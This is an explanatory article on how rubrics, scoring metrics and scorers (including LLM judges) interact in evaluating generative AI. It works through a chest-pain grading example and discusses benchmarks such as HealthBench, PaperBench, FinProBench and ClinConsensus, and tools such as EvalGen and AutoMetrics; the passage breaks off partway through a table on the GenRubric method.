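# Rubrics, metrics and scorers in the evaluation of generative AI

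## What the three layers are

Evaluating generative AI means judging what chatbots and similar systems produce and summarising those judgements in numbers, so that people can compare systems. An answer key is enough for arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but no key can list every good answer when the output is open-ended, such as medical advice or an essay. Evaluators then need three other things. A *rubric* is a written description of what a good or bad output does. A *metric* is the rule that turns judgements into numbers. A *scorer* is the program, language model or person that makes the judgements.

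Schools faced this problem long before AI laboratories did. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, collected the grades that 53 readers gave to 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and each graded by his or her own standards. Of the nine possible grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about which papers were better and 0 would mean none. More than half of the variation was chance or private taste. In the remainder, the researchers found a core of common agreement and five "schools of thought" that valued different things. Vanguri, in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) About Style*, traces the modern rubric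 to this study because the researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories and reduced those to five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Giving graders written criteria makes sense if they disagree because they are looking for different things, but it is less obviously a remedy for disagreement due to chance.

### A worked example

Evaluators usually divide a rubric into *items*, each a single criterion. Applying one item to one output gives a *verdict*, most often "met" or "not met". The metric gives each item a *weight*, which is the number of points the item adds or subtracts when the output meets it. An *LLM judge* is a large language model used as the scorer, with the output and the rubric in its prompt.

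Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have chest pain. A clinician has written four items for grading the reply, and there are two replies to grade.

| Item | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tells the user to seek emergency care | +10 | met | not met |
| B. Asks how long it has lasted | +5 | not met | met |
| C. Uses plain language | +3 | met | met |
| D. Gives a drug dose without asking about allergies | −8 | met | not met |

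Item D describes a fault, so a reply that meets it loses points. The metric is:

score = (points of the items met) ÷ (sum of the positive points), clipped to the range 0 to 1

The positive points come to 18. Response 1 has 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points and scores 5/18, or 0.28. Response 2 has 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 8/18, or 0.44. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, use the same formula in their open-source software for grading with LLM judges. If a rubric lists only faults, there are no positive points to divide by, so their software starts the score at 1 and lowers it with each penalty.

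The result may look wrong because Response 2 wins without mentioning emergency care. But every verdict in the table is correct, and the rubric does list emergency care. Response 2 wins because item D has a weight of −8. If the weight were −4, Response 1 would have 9 points and win by 0.50 to 0.44; at −5 the two would tie. A clinician could also defend the current ranking, because a careless drug dose can do serious harm. This disagreement is about the metric, so a more accurate scorer would not settle it.

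Clipping negative totals to 0 can erase differences that the scorer recorded. A reply that meets only item D has −8 points, which the metric turns into 0, the same score as an empty reply.

### Why they are separate decisions

A rubric can exist without a metric. Diederich later derived a scale from the 1961 study, with eight criteria of five points each, which a grader weighted and summed. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, argues that Diederich never meant the scale to give a paper a single mark. He wanted a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences over a paper, which requires the criteria but not the total. Others later used the scale to pass or fail papers, which Haswell sees as contrary to everything Diederich stood for in education.

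A rubric's weights can also be lost while its items are kept. RiceChem is a dataset of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, with human verdicts on 27 yes/no items. The raw data did not include the points for each item, so Rao and Callison-Burch recovered them by regression, finding the weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' marks. The recovered weights cluster near whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they account for at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks. So the teaching assistants had been following a fairly strict points scheme. Nobody could have worked out that scheme from the wording of the items, which would have fit a different scheme equally well.

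Changing the scorer alone can change a score substantially. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three AI research assistants (systems that search the literature and write up what they find) on ResearcherBench, a benchmark with 65 questions and 931 weighted yes/no items. They used two LLM judges and kept the rubric and the metric fixed. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's system went from 0.692 to 0.810, and xAI's from 0.579 to 0.618. A score on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only under Sonnet.

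### The order of design and the order of running

In principle, evaluators design the rubric first, then the metric, then the scorer. The metric's weights apply to rubric items, so the items have to exist first, and it is hard to choose a scorer before knowing what verdicts the metric will take as input. But some evaluators develop their criteria while grading outputs, and others start from what a program can check.

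The scorer runs before the metrics are calculated. *Scoring*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes two steps. Inspect turns the raw output for each sample into a score, then aggregates the scores into metrics that summarise the evaluation. The rubric is not a separate step because it is already present as text in a prompt or a condition in code.

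The order in which the layers run determines how much work an evaluator must redo after a change. An evaluator who has kept the verdict on every item can try new weights with a little arithmetic, as with item D above. A new scorer has to score every output again, but the system under test does not have to regenerate them (Inspect has a command for re-scoring stored logs). Rewording an item makes the old verdicts on that item obsolete, even if the scorer and weights stay the same. An evaluator who has kept only the totals, 0.28 and 0.44, cannot change the weights without going back to the outputs.

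### Two senses of "metric"

The word "metric" covers two rules that people often fail to distinguish. One, like the division by 18, turns the verdicts on a single output into a score for that output. The other, like the average over a thousand conversations, combines the scores of many outputs into a figure for the whole system.

The rule for scoring a single output and the rule for combining scores across outputs are separate choices. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.45 on every conversation, while another scores 0.90 on 40% of conversations and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average score, 0.45 to 0.36, but the second has the higher share of conversations scoring above 0.5, 40% to 0%. Both comparisons use the same rubric, verdicts and rule for scoring a single output.

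The result also depends on when the evaluator clips the scores. If one reply scores −5 points (it meets items C and D) and another scores 13 (it meets A and C), clipping each score before averaging gives 0.36, while averaging first gives 0.22. Neither order is a mistake, but if a report gives the formula without saying when clipping happens, readers can't tell which order was used.

Evaluators often ask a model the same question several times because its answers vary, which adds another level of aggregation. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first combines the repeats of each sample, by default with a mean, and then applies the metric across samples.

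### The words in use

Software for evaluation does not share a vocabulary, and the differences are large enough to mislead.

In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Scorers*, scorers "define one or more metrics" for aggregating scores, such as accuracy or a mean, and whoever sets up the task can replace these with others. "Metric" here means only a summary over many outputs. The division by 18 would be in the scorer's code. The four chest-pain items would most naturally go into the target, the field that holds the correct answer or, for a grading model, guidance on what counts as correct.

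Google's evaluation service uses "metric" to cover the rubric, the scorer and the arithmetic together. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* lists a metric called "general quality". To compute it, the service writes a set of items for each prompt, has the Gemini 2.5 Flash model check the response against them, and returns the passing rate. Unless the user pins a version, the metric's name refers to the latest one. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* uses the word even more broadly, applying it both to a prompt that asks a model to rate a story's simplicity from 1 to 5 and to a few lines of code that search a response for the word "magic".

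Autorubric comes closest to the division into three. Rao and Callison-Burch call the items criteria and the scorer a judge or grader. They attach the weights to the criteria, which makes the weights part of the rubric. They call the arithmetic aggregation, a word they also use for the vote when several judges rule on the same item. "Metric" in their paper mostly means a statistic for how well a judge agrees with reference labels, which are verdicts, usually from trained people, that evaluators use to check a scorer. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, written for its PyRIT tool, likewise uses the word for measurements of the scorer itself.

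Their definition of a rubric is also the older, educational one, which includes descriptions of performance levels as well as criteria. Writers on education who use the term strictly would call the chest-pain list a checklist. AI evaluators mostly ignore the distinction.

Some other sources reverse Google's nesting. EleutherAI's *Custom Scorers* documents an evaluation harness in which a scorer is the entire pipeline, including metrics and aggregation. In NVIDIA's evaluator, the values the scorer returns "become the reported metrics". UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* uses the two terms for the same thing when it recommends "a binary success metric as its main scorer".

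These differences in terminology don't matter to people who use only one tool, but they make a reported change of metric ambiguous to everyone else. A user of Inspect would probably take it to mean a new way of averaging, while a user of Google's service could equally take it to mean new items or a new judge.

### How each layer limits the others

A vague item leaves the scorer to decide part of the rubric. Vanguri collected 120 rubrics from writing teachers and found the word "style" in 23 of them, with seven different meanings. In eight it meant something like eloquence and in another eight something like rhetoric. In the rest it meant tone, mechanics, sentence structure, documentation or word choice. This evidence is indirect, because it compares different rubrics rather than different readers of the same one, but a scorer who sees the word without a definition still has to pick a meaning.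 Item C, "uses plain language", has the same weakness, since one scorer will pass a reply that contains "myocardial infarction" with an explanation in brackets and another will not. Even item A leaves it unclear whether "Go to hospital if it gets worse" counts as telling the user to seek emergency care.

The scorer in turn limits what the rubric can contain. A scorer that can answer only yes or no rules out graded items, such as rating the plainness of the language from 1 to 5. A program that searches for words is even more limited. If it checked item A by searching for "emergency", it would pass a reply that says there is no emergency. An institution's policy can also set the limit. In its standard for autonomous-systems tasks, UK AISI asks contributors to use grading models only to match answers against known correct ones, and discourages asking a model for numerical ratings because of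 "known accuracy and bias issues". A task author who follows this standard cannot include the 1-to-5 item, however well it is worded.

A more flexible scorer makes graded items possible, but they are more demanding to score. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On the one yes/no item, factual accuracy, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On the four graded items, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one step in 85% to 93%. They warn against inferring a general ranking of item types from these results, and rightly so, since the set had only one yes/no item. How much a one-step miss matters depends on the metric. With a pass mark at level 4, some of these misses produce a wrong pass or fail. In an average, misses cancel out if they fall evenly on both sides, but here the judge was too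 generous, by 0.17 overall.

Graded items and items with unordered options also need numbers before the metric can use them. A scorer can choose between "too short", "about right" and "too long", but a formula can't add up the answers until someone assigns a value to each option. Autorubric requires the rubric's author to specify these values, each between 0 and 1.

If the metric gives all items the same weight, the weight of each topic depends on how the author divides the rubric into items. Suppose the score is the share of items A, B and C that a reply meets. Emergency care, item A, is then worth a third of the score. If the clinician splits item A into "mentions emergency care" and "does so in the first sentence", emergency care is worth half, even though the metric is unchanged. Other rules for combining verdicts, such as failing any reply that misses item A, also change how much each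 item counts.

A scorer that may decline to answer forces a further choice on the metric. Autorubric lets a judge report that it cannot assess an item. If that happens with item C on Response 2, the evaluator can drop the item from both halves of the division, which gives 5/15, or 0.33, or count it as unmet, which gives 5/18, or 0.28. (Inspect, for its part, leaves samples without a verdict out of its metrics.)

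Finally, the weights determine which of the scorer's errors matter. The table shows each reply's score if the scorer misjudges one item and judges the rest correctly.

| Item misjudged | Response 1 (correct score 0.28) | Response 2 (correct score 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| A (+10) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B (+5) | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| C (+3) | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| D (−8) | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Item A has the largest weight, and a wrong verdict on it more than doubles the score of Response 2. The scorer's accuracy on A therefore matters most to anyone who reports absolute scores. But an error on A never changes which of these two replies wins, because it widens the gap between them. An error on B or D reverses the ranking, whichever reply it affects, and an error on C can at most produce a tie. So a scorer that is right 95% of the time might be fine or useless for choosing between the two chatbots, depending on which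 items it gets wrong.

All these limits assume that people keep the layers consistent with one another. Suppose the clinician rewrites item A to require the emergency advice in the first sentence, but nobody updates the judge's prompt. The scores keep the same format and weights, but they still measure the old item. *Drift* is a change to one layer that nobody carries into the others. It causes no error message because each layer still works by itself.

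## The case for writing the rubric first

One way to prevent drift is to fix one layer and derive the other two from it. Many benchmark designers fix the rubric. Subject experts write down what a good output does, decide how much each item matters, and only then look for a scorer that can apply the items. If a scorer handles an item badly, they look for a better scorer before they consider dropping it from the rubric.

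The main argument for writing the rubric first is that a score means little without a definition of what it measures. Every evaluation has some definition, but if nobody writes it down, it ends up scattered across the judge's prompt, the scoring formula and the habits of the people who label outputs. Outsiders can then see the score but can't easily argue with the definition behind it.

### Four levels of measurement

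Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, make this argument with a framework from political science, and they develop it further in *Position* (2025). Adcock and Collier published the original framework in 2001 to help researchers measure contested ideas. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is the whole range of things people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
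- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, specific enough to say which observable features count.
- The *measurement instruments* are the procedures and materials that produce the numbers, such as guidelines for annotators, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the values that come out for particular outputs.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A definition such as "text that threatens people's dignity" is still too broad to measure, so they narrow it to linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is an *indicator*, and the sum of the indicators is the extent of demeaning text in an output. They settle all this before asking whether sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers should do the counting.

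These levels don't correspond one to one with rubric, metric and scorer. Rubric items are indicators, so they belong to the systematized concept, but the instructions and examples that help a grader apply them are instruments. The metric is also split, because Wallach and colleagues put the rule for combining indicators in the systematized concept and the procedure that carries it out among the instruments. The scorer is purely an instrument.

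The table takes "safe medical advice" through the four levels, using the chest-pain example.

| Level | "Safe medical advice" | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Advice that does no harm, gets sick people to a doctor in time, admits uncertainty and doesn't send healthy people to hospital | None yet |
| Systematized concept | The reply tells the user to seek emergency care and gives no drug dose without asking about allergies; the first is worth +10 and the second fault −8 | Rubric items and weights |
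| Measurement instruments | Grading instructions, an LLM judge, the code that adds up the points | Scorer and the working parts of the metric |
| Measurements | "Met" for item A; 0.28 for Response 1; an average for the chatbot | Verdicts and scores |

The hardest choices are between the first two rows. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a chatbot can do harm by failing to send someone to emergency care, but burdens the health system if it sends people there unnecessarily. A cardiologist and the head of an overcrowded emergency department might both want "safe" advice and still write different rubric items. Setting the weights also involves deciding what safe advice is, so whether a careless drug dose should lose 8 points or 4 is a question for clinicians rather than for whoever writes the code.

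### Arguing about definitions and finding faults

An explicit definition lets people who can't read code take part in the argument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which could be defined as speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. Someone from an affected group can object to the first definition because it leaves out insults that don't threaten anyone. They would find it much harder to discover the same omission from a trained classifier's behaviour.

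StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, were built without this step, according to Wallach and colleagues. Their designers went straight from a broad definition of stereotyping to instruments that relied on crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to interpret the definition themselves, and their interpretations may have contradicted each other. It is therefore unclear what the two tests measure.

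Keeping the levels apart also makes a bad score easier to diagnose. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench conversation about a haemophilia patient who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling after treatment. They list four items:

- The reply tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10).
- The reply fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
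- The reply mentions fluid resuscitation (+7).
- The reply gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8).

Their own medical assistant met only the second and third, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25. Readers could object to this result in at least three ways. If they find a call for help in the reply, they are disputing a verdict, and the scorer needs checking. The other two objections are questions for physicians. Readers may dispute the weights, because they think 20 points is too large a gap between an early call for help and none at all, or the item itself, because they think a clinician already treating the patient doesn't need to be told to call for help.

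A fourth possible disagreement is about clipping. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues would turn this −3 into a 0. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the benchmark for the Inspect software, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) both allow negative scores for single conversations and clip only the average. That choice is part of the metric, so people can settle it without reopening the medical questions.

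### HealthBench

HealthBench is a large example of this approach. According to Inspect Evals, it has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 rubric items, and OpenAI researchers built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians contributed over a period of 11 months. For that paper's own set of criteria, which is more reusable, two experts took several weeks to do the validation and annotation.

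Physicians wrote the items for each conversation, and every item has a nonzero value between −10 and 10. About 39% of the items concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context (16%), quality of communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). Because each item has one of these labels, evaluators can score each kind of behaviour separately.

Most items apply to a single conversation, like the one about the dose of clotting factor. But HealthBench also has 34 *consensus* items, which recur across many conversations and cover important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. One requires an emergency referral to appear early and clearly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the rubrics of 3,474 conversations to grade Google's AI Overviews. Of the 41,180 items in those rubrics, 35,028 (85%) belonged to one conversation and 6,152 (15%) were shared.

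A rubric item written for a single conversation can name the right treatment, which an item shared across conversations is too general to do. But a shared item is much easier to check, because physicians can judge whether thousands of replies meet it. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts for testing scorers, all on its 34 consensus items. The more specific items that make up most of the benchmark have no comparable check.

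Agreeing on a rubric item in advance doesn't guarantee agreement about whether a particular reply satisfies it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians applying the consensus items gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Which item they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the statistical model, which suggests that better wording would help only a little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Repairing the test conversations might therefore be more useful than rewriting the rubric, although missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation.

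In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes/no items each, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) also derived a metric from the finished rubric. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had a separate group of physicians grade the answers. The average answer met 10.19 items, so they set a threshold of 10. A reply that meets nine items or fewer scores 0, and each further item adds 1/21, up to 1 for all 30. Since the threshold came from physicians' answers, it didn't depend on the LLM judge that would later grade the models.

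The same exercise raises a doubt about the rubric, because practising physicians met only about a third of the items that other physicians had written for a good answer. They may have written short answers, but experts writing a rubric in advance may also include many things that a good answer can leave out.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics needed hundreds of items per task, and each is organized as a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and each level below divides the requirements above it into more specific ones. The designers kept dividing until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, or *leaves*, in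 total.

A leaf can check that the agent has written the right code, that the code has run, or that the results match the paper's. In principle the third kind would be enough, since replication means matching the results. The other two give partial credit to an agent that writes correct code but never gets it to run.

The judge grades only the leaves, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each requirement has a weight relative to its *siblings*, the other requirements under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose the top requirement has two children, "methods implemented" with weight 3 and "results match" with weight 1. The first has two leaves, with weights 2 and 1, and the agent passes only the heavier one. "Methods implemented" then scores 2/3. If "results match" scores 0, the submission scores (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 50%.

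This structure lets an author add detail without changing how much a topic counts. Splitting the emergency-care item in the flat list raised its share of the score from a third to a half. In a tree, the two new items would sit under the old one and divide its third between them. This matters in PaperBench because its rubrics range from 69 leaves to 1,963. If the metric pooled all the leaves, one paper would supply almost a quarter of the total score. The main metric instead averages the scores of the 20 papers, so each counts equally.

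A fixed rubric also let Starace and colleagues compare scorers directly. They graded several replication attempts by hand, then tested five models as judges on the same leaves of the rubric. One model was almost as accurate as the best at about a tenth of the cost, so they used it without having to change any requirements.

Each paper's rubric took many tens of hours to produce. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The researchers contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

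Starace and colleagues also concede two points that weaken the strictest version of the view. They say that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, so an agent's score depends partly on which one was chosen. They also note that a more reliable judge would not need requirements divided so finely, which means they chose the level of detail partly to suit the scorer, even though the rubric came first. Wallach and colleagues likewise accept that cost and feasibility often force people to revise the definition. Few evaluators can finish a rubric in one attempt, so writing it first is best understood as a rule that the rubric has authority over the metric and the scorer.

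### Checking a rubric before use

If the other layers depend on the rubric, a mistake in it will affect everything that follows. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI agents on financial work such as research reports and compliance analyses, therefore tests its rubrics before using them. Language models produce these rubrics by extracting professional standards from 1,723 real documents. To avoid copying one writer's habits, the researchers keep a standard for an occupation only if it appears in at least 60% of that occupation's documents.

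Each rubric has to pass three gates:

1. Automated checks confirm, among other things, that every explicit requirement in the task has an item and that every item has a definite scoring rule.
2. Evaluators use the rubric to score work of known and different quality, to see whether it separates the good from the bad.
3. Two independent evaluators score the same document, and their agreement has to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Items that cause disagreement need rewording or removal.

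A rubric that fails is redrafted. The gates catch different faults. Only the second would catch a rubric that covers every requirement but gives excellent and mediocre reports the same score.

The third gate is weaker than it sounds because language models can serve as the two evaluators. In the main experiment, agreement among four LLM judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent annotation by finance professionals. Their result shows that several models interpret the items similarly, but they could all agree on an item that no professional would endorse. This gate also gives scorers some power over the rubric, which may lose an important standard if judges can't apply it consistently.

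The evidence for using real documents is better. The researchers extracted standards from held-out documents and counted how many each rubric covered. In 30 occupations whose documents are common on the public internet, rubrics from a model that saw only the task covered 89.2% of the standards, almost as many as the 90.7% covered by rubrics from the researchers' method. In 27 occupations that were more specialised, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. A model can apparently write a reasonable rubric for familiar work without help, but it misses many of the conventions of specialised work.

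### What goes wrong in finished rubrics

The case for writing the rubric first depends on how good rubrics are in practice. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined 85 rubrics from five sources, two written by human experts and three generated by models. Three experts annotated each rubric, which gave 255 annotations. They began with open-ended criticisms, which GPT-5.2 turned into a first list of failure types. The experts then revised the list over four rounds until they found nothing new to add.

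The final list has eight types. The examples below are from the paper, and the last two columns give the share of human-written and model-generated rubrics with each fault.

| Failure type | Example | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | A single ten-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26.3% | 60.0% |
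| Ungrounded | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, without the correct totals | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Five academic citations required in a haiku about winter | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line; the items cover only tone and grammar | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Points for at least ten pros and ten cons, whether or not they are relevant | 0.0% | 13.3% |
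| Low signal | The task is to return only a database query; the items are "helpful" and "appropriate tone" | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" | 26.3% | 23.3% |

The human experts' most common fault was writing rubrics that measured the wrong thing or made demands that the task didn't justify, so good answers would lose points. Nearly two thirds of their rubrics had this fault, which is a problem for anyone who wants experts to fix the definition in advance. Models made this mistake much less often, but most of their rubrics relied on subjective terms and left the scorer to decide what they meant. Writing the rubric first should prevent the scorer from setting part of the definition in this way.

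These percentages appear to come from a small sample of about 19 human-written and 30 model-generated rubrics, so a single human-written rubric changes its group's percentage by more than five points. The gaps between the groups for subjective and for misaligned or rigid rubrics are probably too large to be due to chance, but the gaps for ungrounded, missing and redundant criteria could easily be. The two groups also came from different datasets with different tasks, so the gaps may not be due only to who wrote the rubrics. Annotators agreed less often about "misaligned or rigid" than about any other type (80% of the time, compared with 87% overall), since people differ over when a demand becomes unreasonable.

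It is also uncertain how much these faults matter in practice. Qi and colleagues found that having more types of fault in a rubric was associated with more disagreement between LLM judges and human preferences, but the correlation was only 0.162, so the number of faults explained less than 3% of the variation. Rubrics averaged 3.66 faults in cases of disagreement and 3.15 in cases of agreement. The test covered only two of the model-generated sources, so it doesn't show whether the rigidity of human-written rubrics does more damage. A simple count also gives a duplicated item the same weight as a missing one. The correlation may be weak partly because a judge can disagree with people for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

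Given this comparison, Qi and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Models would generate a broad set of items, and experts would then sharpen the vague ones and correct any that don't fit the task. The rubric would still come first, but experts would no longer have to write it from scratch. Human review seems necessary for now. When GPT-5.2 was given the list of failure types and asked to find them in 50 other rubrics, it did well on subjective wording but didn't correctly identify any hackable rubric. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether rubrics repaired this way lead to better evaluations.

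## The case for finding the criteria by grading

Experts who write a rubric before seeing the outputs have to predict what those outputs will be like, and the human-written rubrics that Qi and colleagues examined suggest that they often predict badly. Some evaluators therefore grade a batch of outputs first and develop the rubric from the grading.

The case for grading first is that some criteria don't exist until somebody has seen an output. Language models make mistakes that few people would think to forbid in advance. Ordinary words also leave cases undecided. A clinician who asks for "plain language" may not have decided whether "myocardial infarction" qualifies until a chatbot writes it. Other criteria depend on the range of outputs. An evaluator may be able to set a sensible length limit only after seeing which lengths are typical and whether the unusually long replies ramble. If this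 is right, even an expert can't finish a rubric before seeing outputs.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found evidence for this view when they watched developers use EvalGen, their tool for building automatic checks on a prompt's outputs. EvalGen works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Developers can also write their own criteria, or grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.
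2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. Each is either a short Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge, and EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.
3. While this happens, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. EvalGen compares every candidate with the grades. A check's *coverage* is the share of bad outputs that it fails, and its *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate with the best balance of the two, as long as its false failure rate stays under a limit.
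5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match the grades.

The grades therefore select the scorer, while reading the outputs may lead the developer to change the rubric.

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses its criteria automatically. On 100 product descriptions, both systems wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, and SPADE caught 49% with nine. On 84 summaries of medical calls, the two tied, and each caught only a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves in this test, so it is stronger evidence for having people choose the criteria than for grading.

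The evidence comes from a study of nine developers who had built products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that extracts well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Others hadn't considered whether a tweet containing "#Nike" should yield "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. The two developers who graded before choosing any criteria found this useful, but people who graded first still revised their criteria later.

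Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't work out their criteria without grading some. Criteria drift differs from drift between layers, because a person who changes a criterion can keep the layers consistent by updating everything else. EvalGen made such changes difficult, because developers who wanted to add a criterion halfway through grading had to start the process again. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen would then have used those grades to select checks for a standard the developer no longer held.

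The study was small, and its volunteers worked briefly on somebody else's task, so it can't show whether their criteria would have settled after a few more hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would have, because participants were changing their criteria to suit the outputs, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare the process to courts refining legal standards case by case, and to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common errors.

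The two kinds of revision should also be treated differently. The hashtag problem exposed a question that the original instruction had left open. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have been a considered judgement that the first rule was too strict or a concession to what the model could manage, and the developer would make the same edit in either case.

### From ratings to a metric

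If people recognise quality more easily than they can define it, software might infer the criteria from their ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *AutoMetrics*, a four-stage system that does this with fewer than 100 ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up.

AutoMetrics starts by generating 17 candidate measures for the task, most of them single criteria or short rubrics for an LLM judge. It then adds measures from a library of 48 published ones and narrows the pool to the 30 that seem most relevant. Next, it uses regression. It runs every measure on the rated outputs, puts the results on a common scale, and finds the weighted combination that varies most closely with the human ratings. In the simplest version, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings, so a measure with a correlation of 0.4 counts twice as much as one with 0.2. The system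 keeps the five measures with the largest weights, refits, and drops any generated measure whose weight is negative. Finally, it writes a report for the user.

This reverses the procedure in HealthBench, where physicians decided how many points each item was worth, because the weights here are estimates of what the raters already valued. One weakness of weighting by correlation is that two measures of nearly the same quality both receive full weight, which counts that quality twice.

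Ryan and colleagues tested the results with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they are opposite. The table compares AutoMetrics with the best of the alternatives the researchers tried, which included published metrics, a plain LLM judge and a small model trained on the ratings.

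| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Best alternative | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.272 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Code completion | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Travel planning | 0.365 | 0.353 | −0.034 | 0.223 |

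AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks with one judge model and on three with the other, but most of its leads were small. Even its best result, 0.382, means that it ordered about 69% of pairs as people did, ignoring ties. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. The travel planning task had only 37 ratings for training, few enough that a measure can match them by luck. AutoMetrics therefore uses only generated measures by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

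They also found that measures produced with one model worked less well when another model applied them. The criteria are in plain English, but the system had selected them based on how a particular judge applied them. Anyone who replaces the judge should therefore derive the criteria again.

### A generator that learns without ratings

A rubric inferred from rated outputs can only capture differences that appear in those outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *GenRubric* to rubric generators that learn from people's preferences between responses. Their own generator, GenRubric, first imitates existing rubrics and then learns from questions alone.

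For each question, the generator writes eight rubrics. A separate, fixed language model then writes one response for each rubric, aiming to satisfy it, and every response is scored against all eight rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if the response written for it also scores well on the other rubrics. The idea is that a comprehensive rubric, unlike a narrow one, will lead to a response that also meets requirements in other rubrics.

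Suppose there are three rubrics for the chest-pain question, all with equally weighted items. The first asks for emergency care, a question about duration, and plain language. The second has only the first two of these items and the third has only plain language. If each response does exactly what its rubric requires, the scores are:

| Response written for | On rubric 1 | On rubric 2 | On rubric 3 | Average (reward) |
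|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
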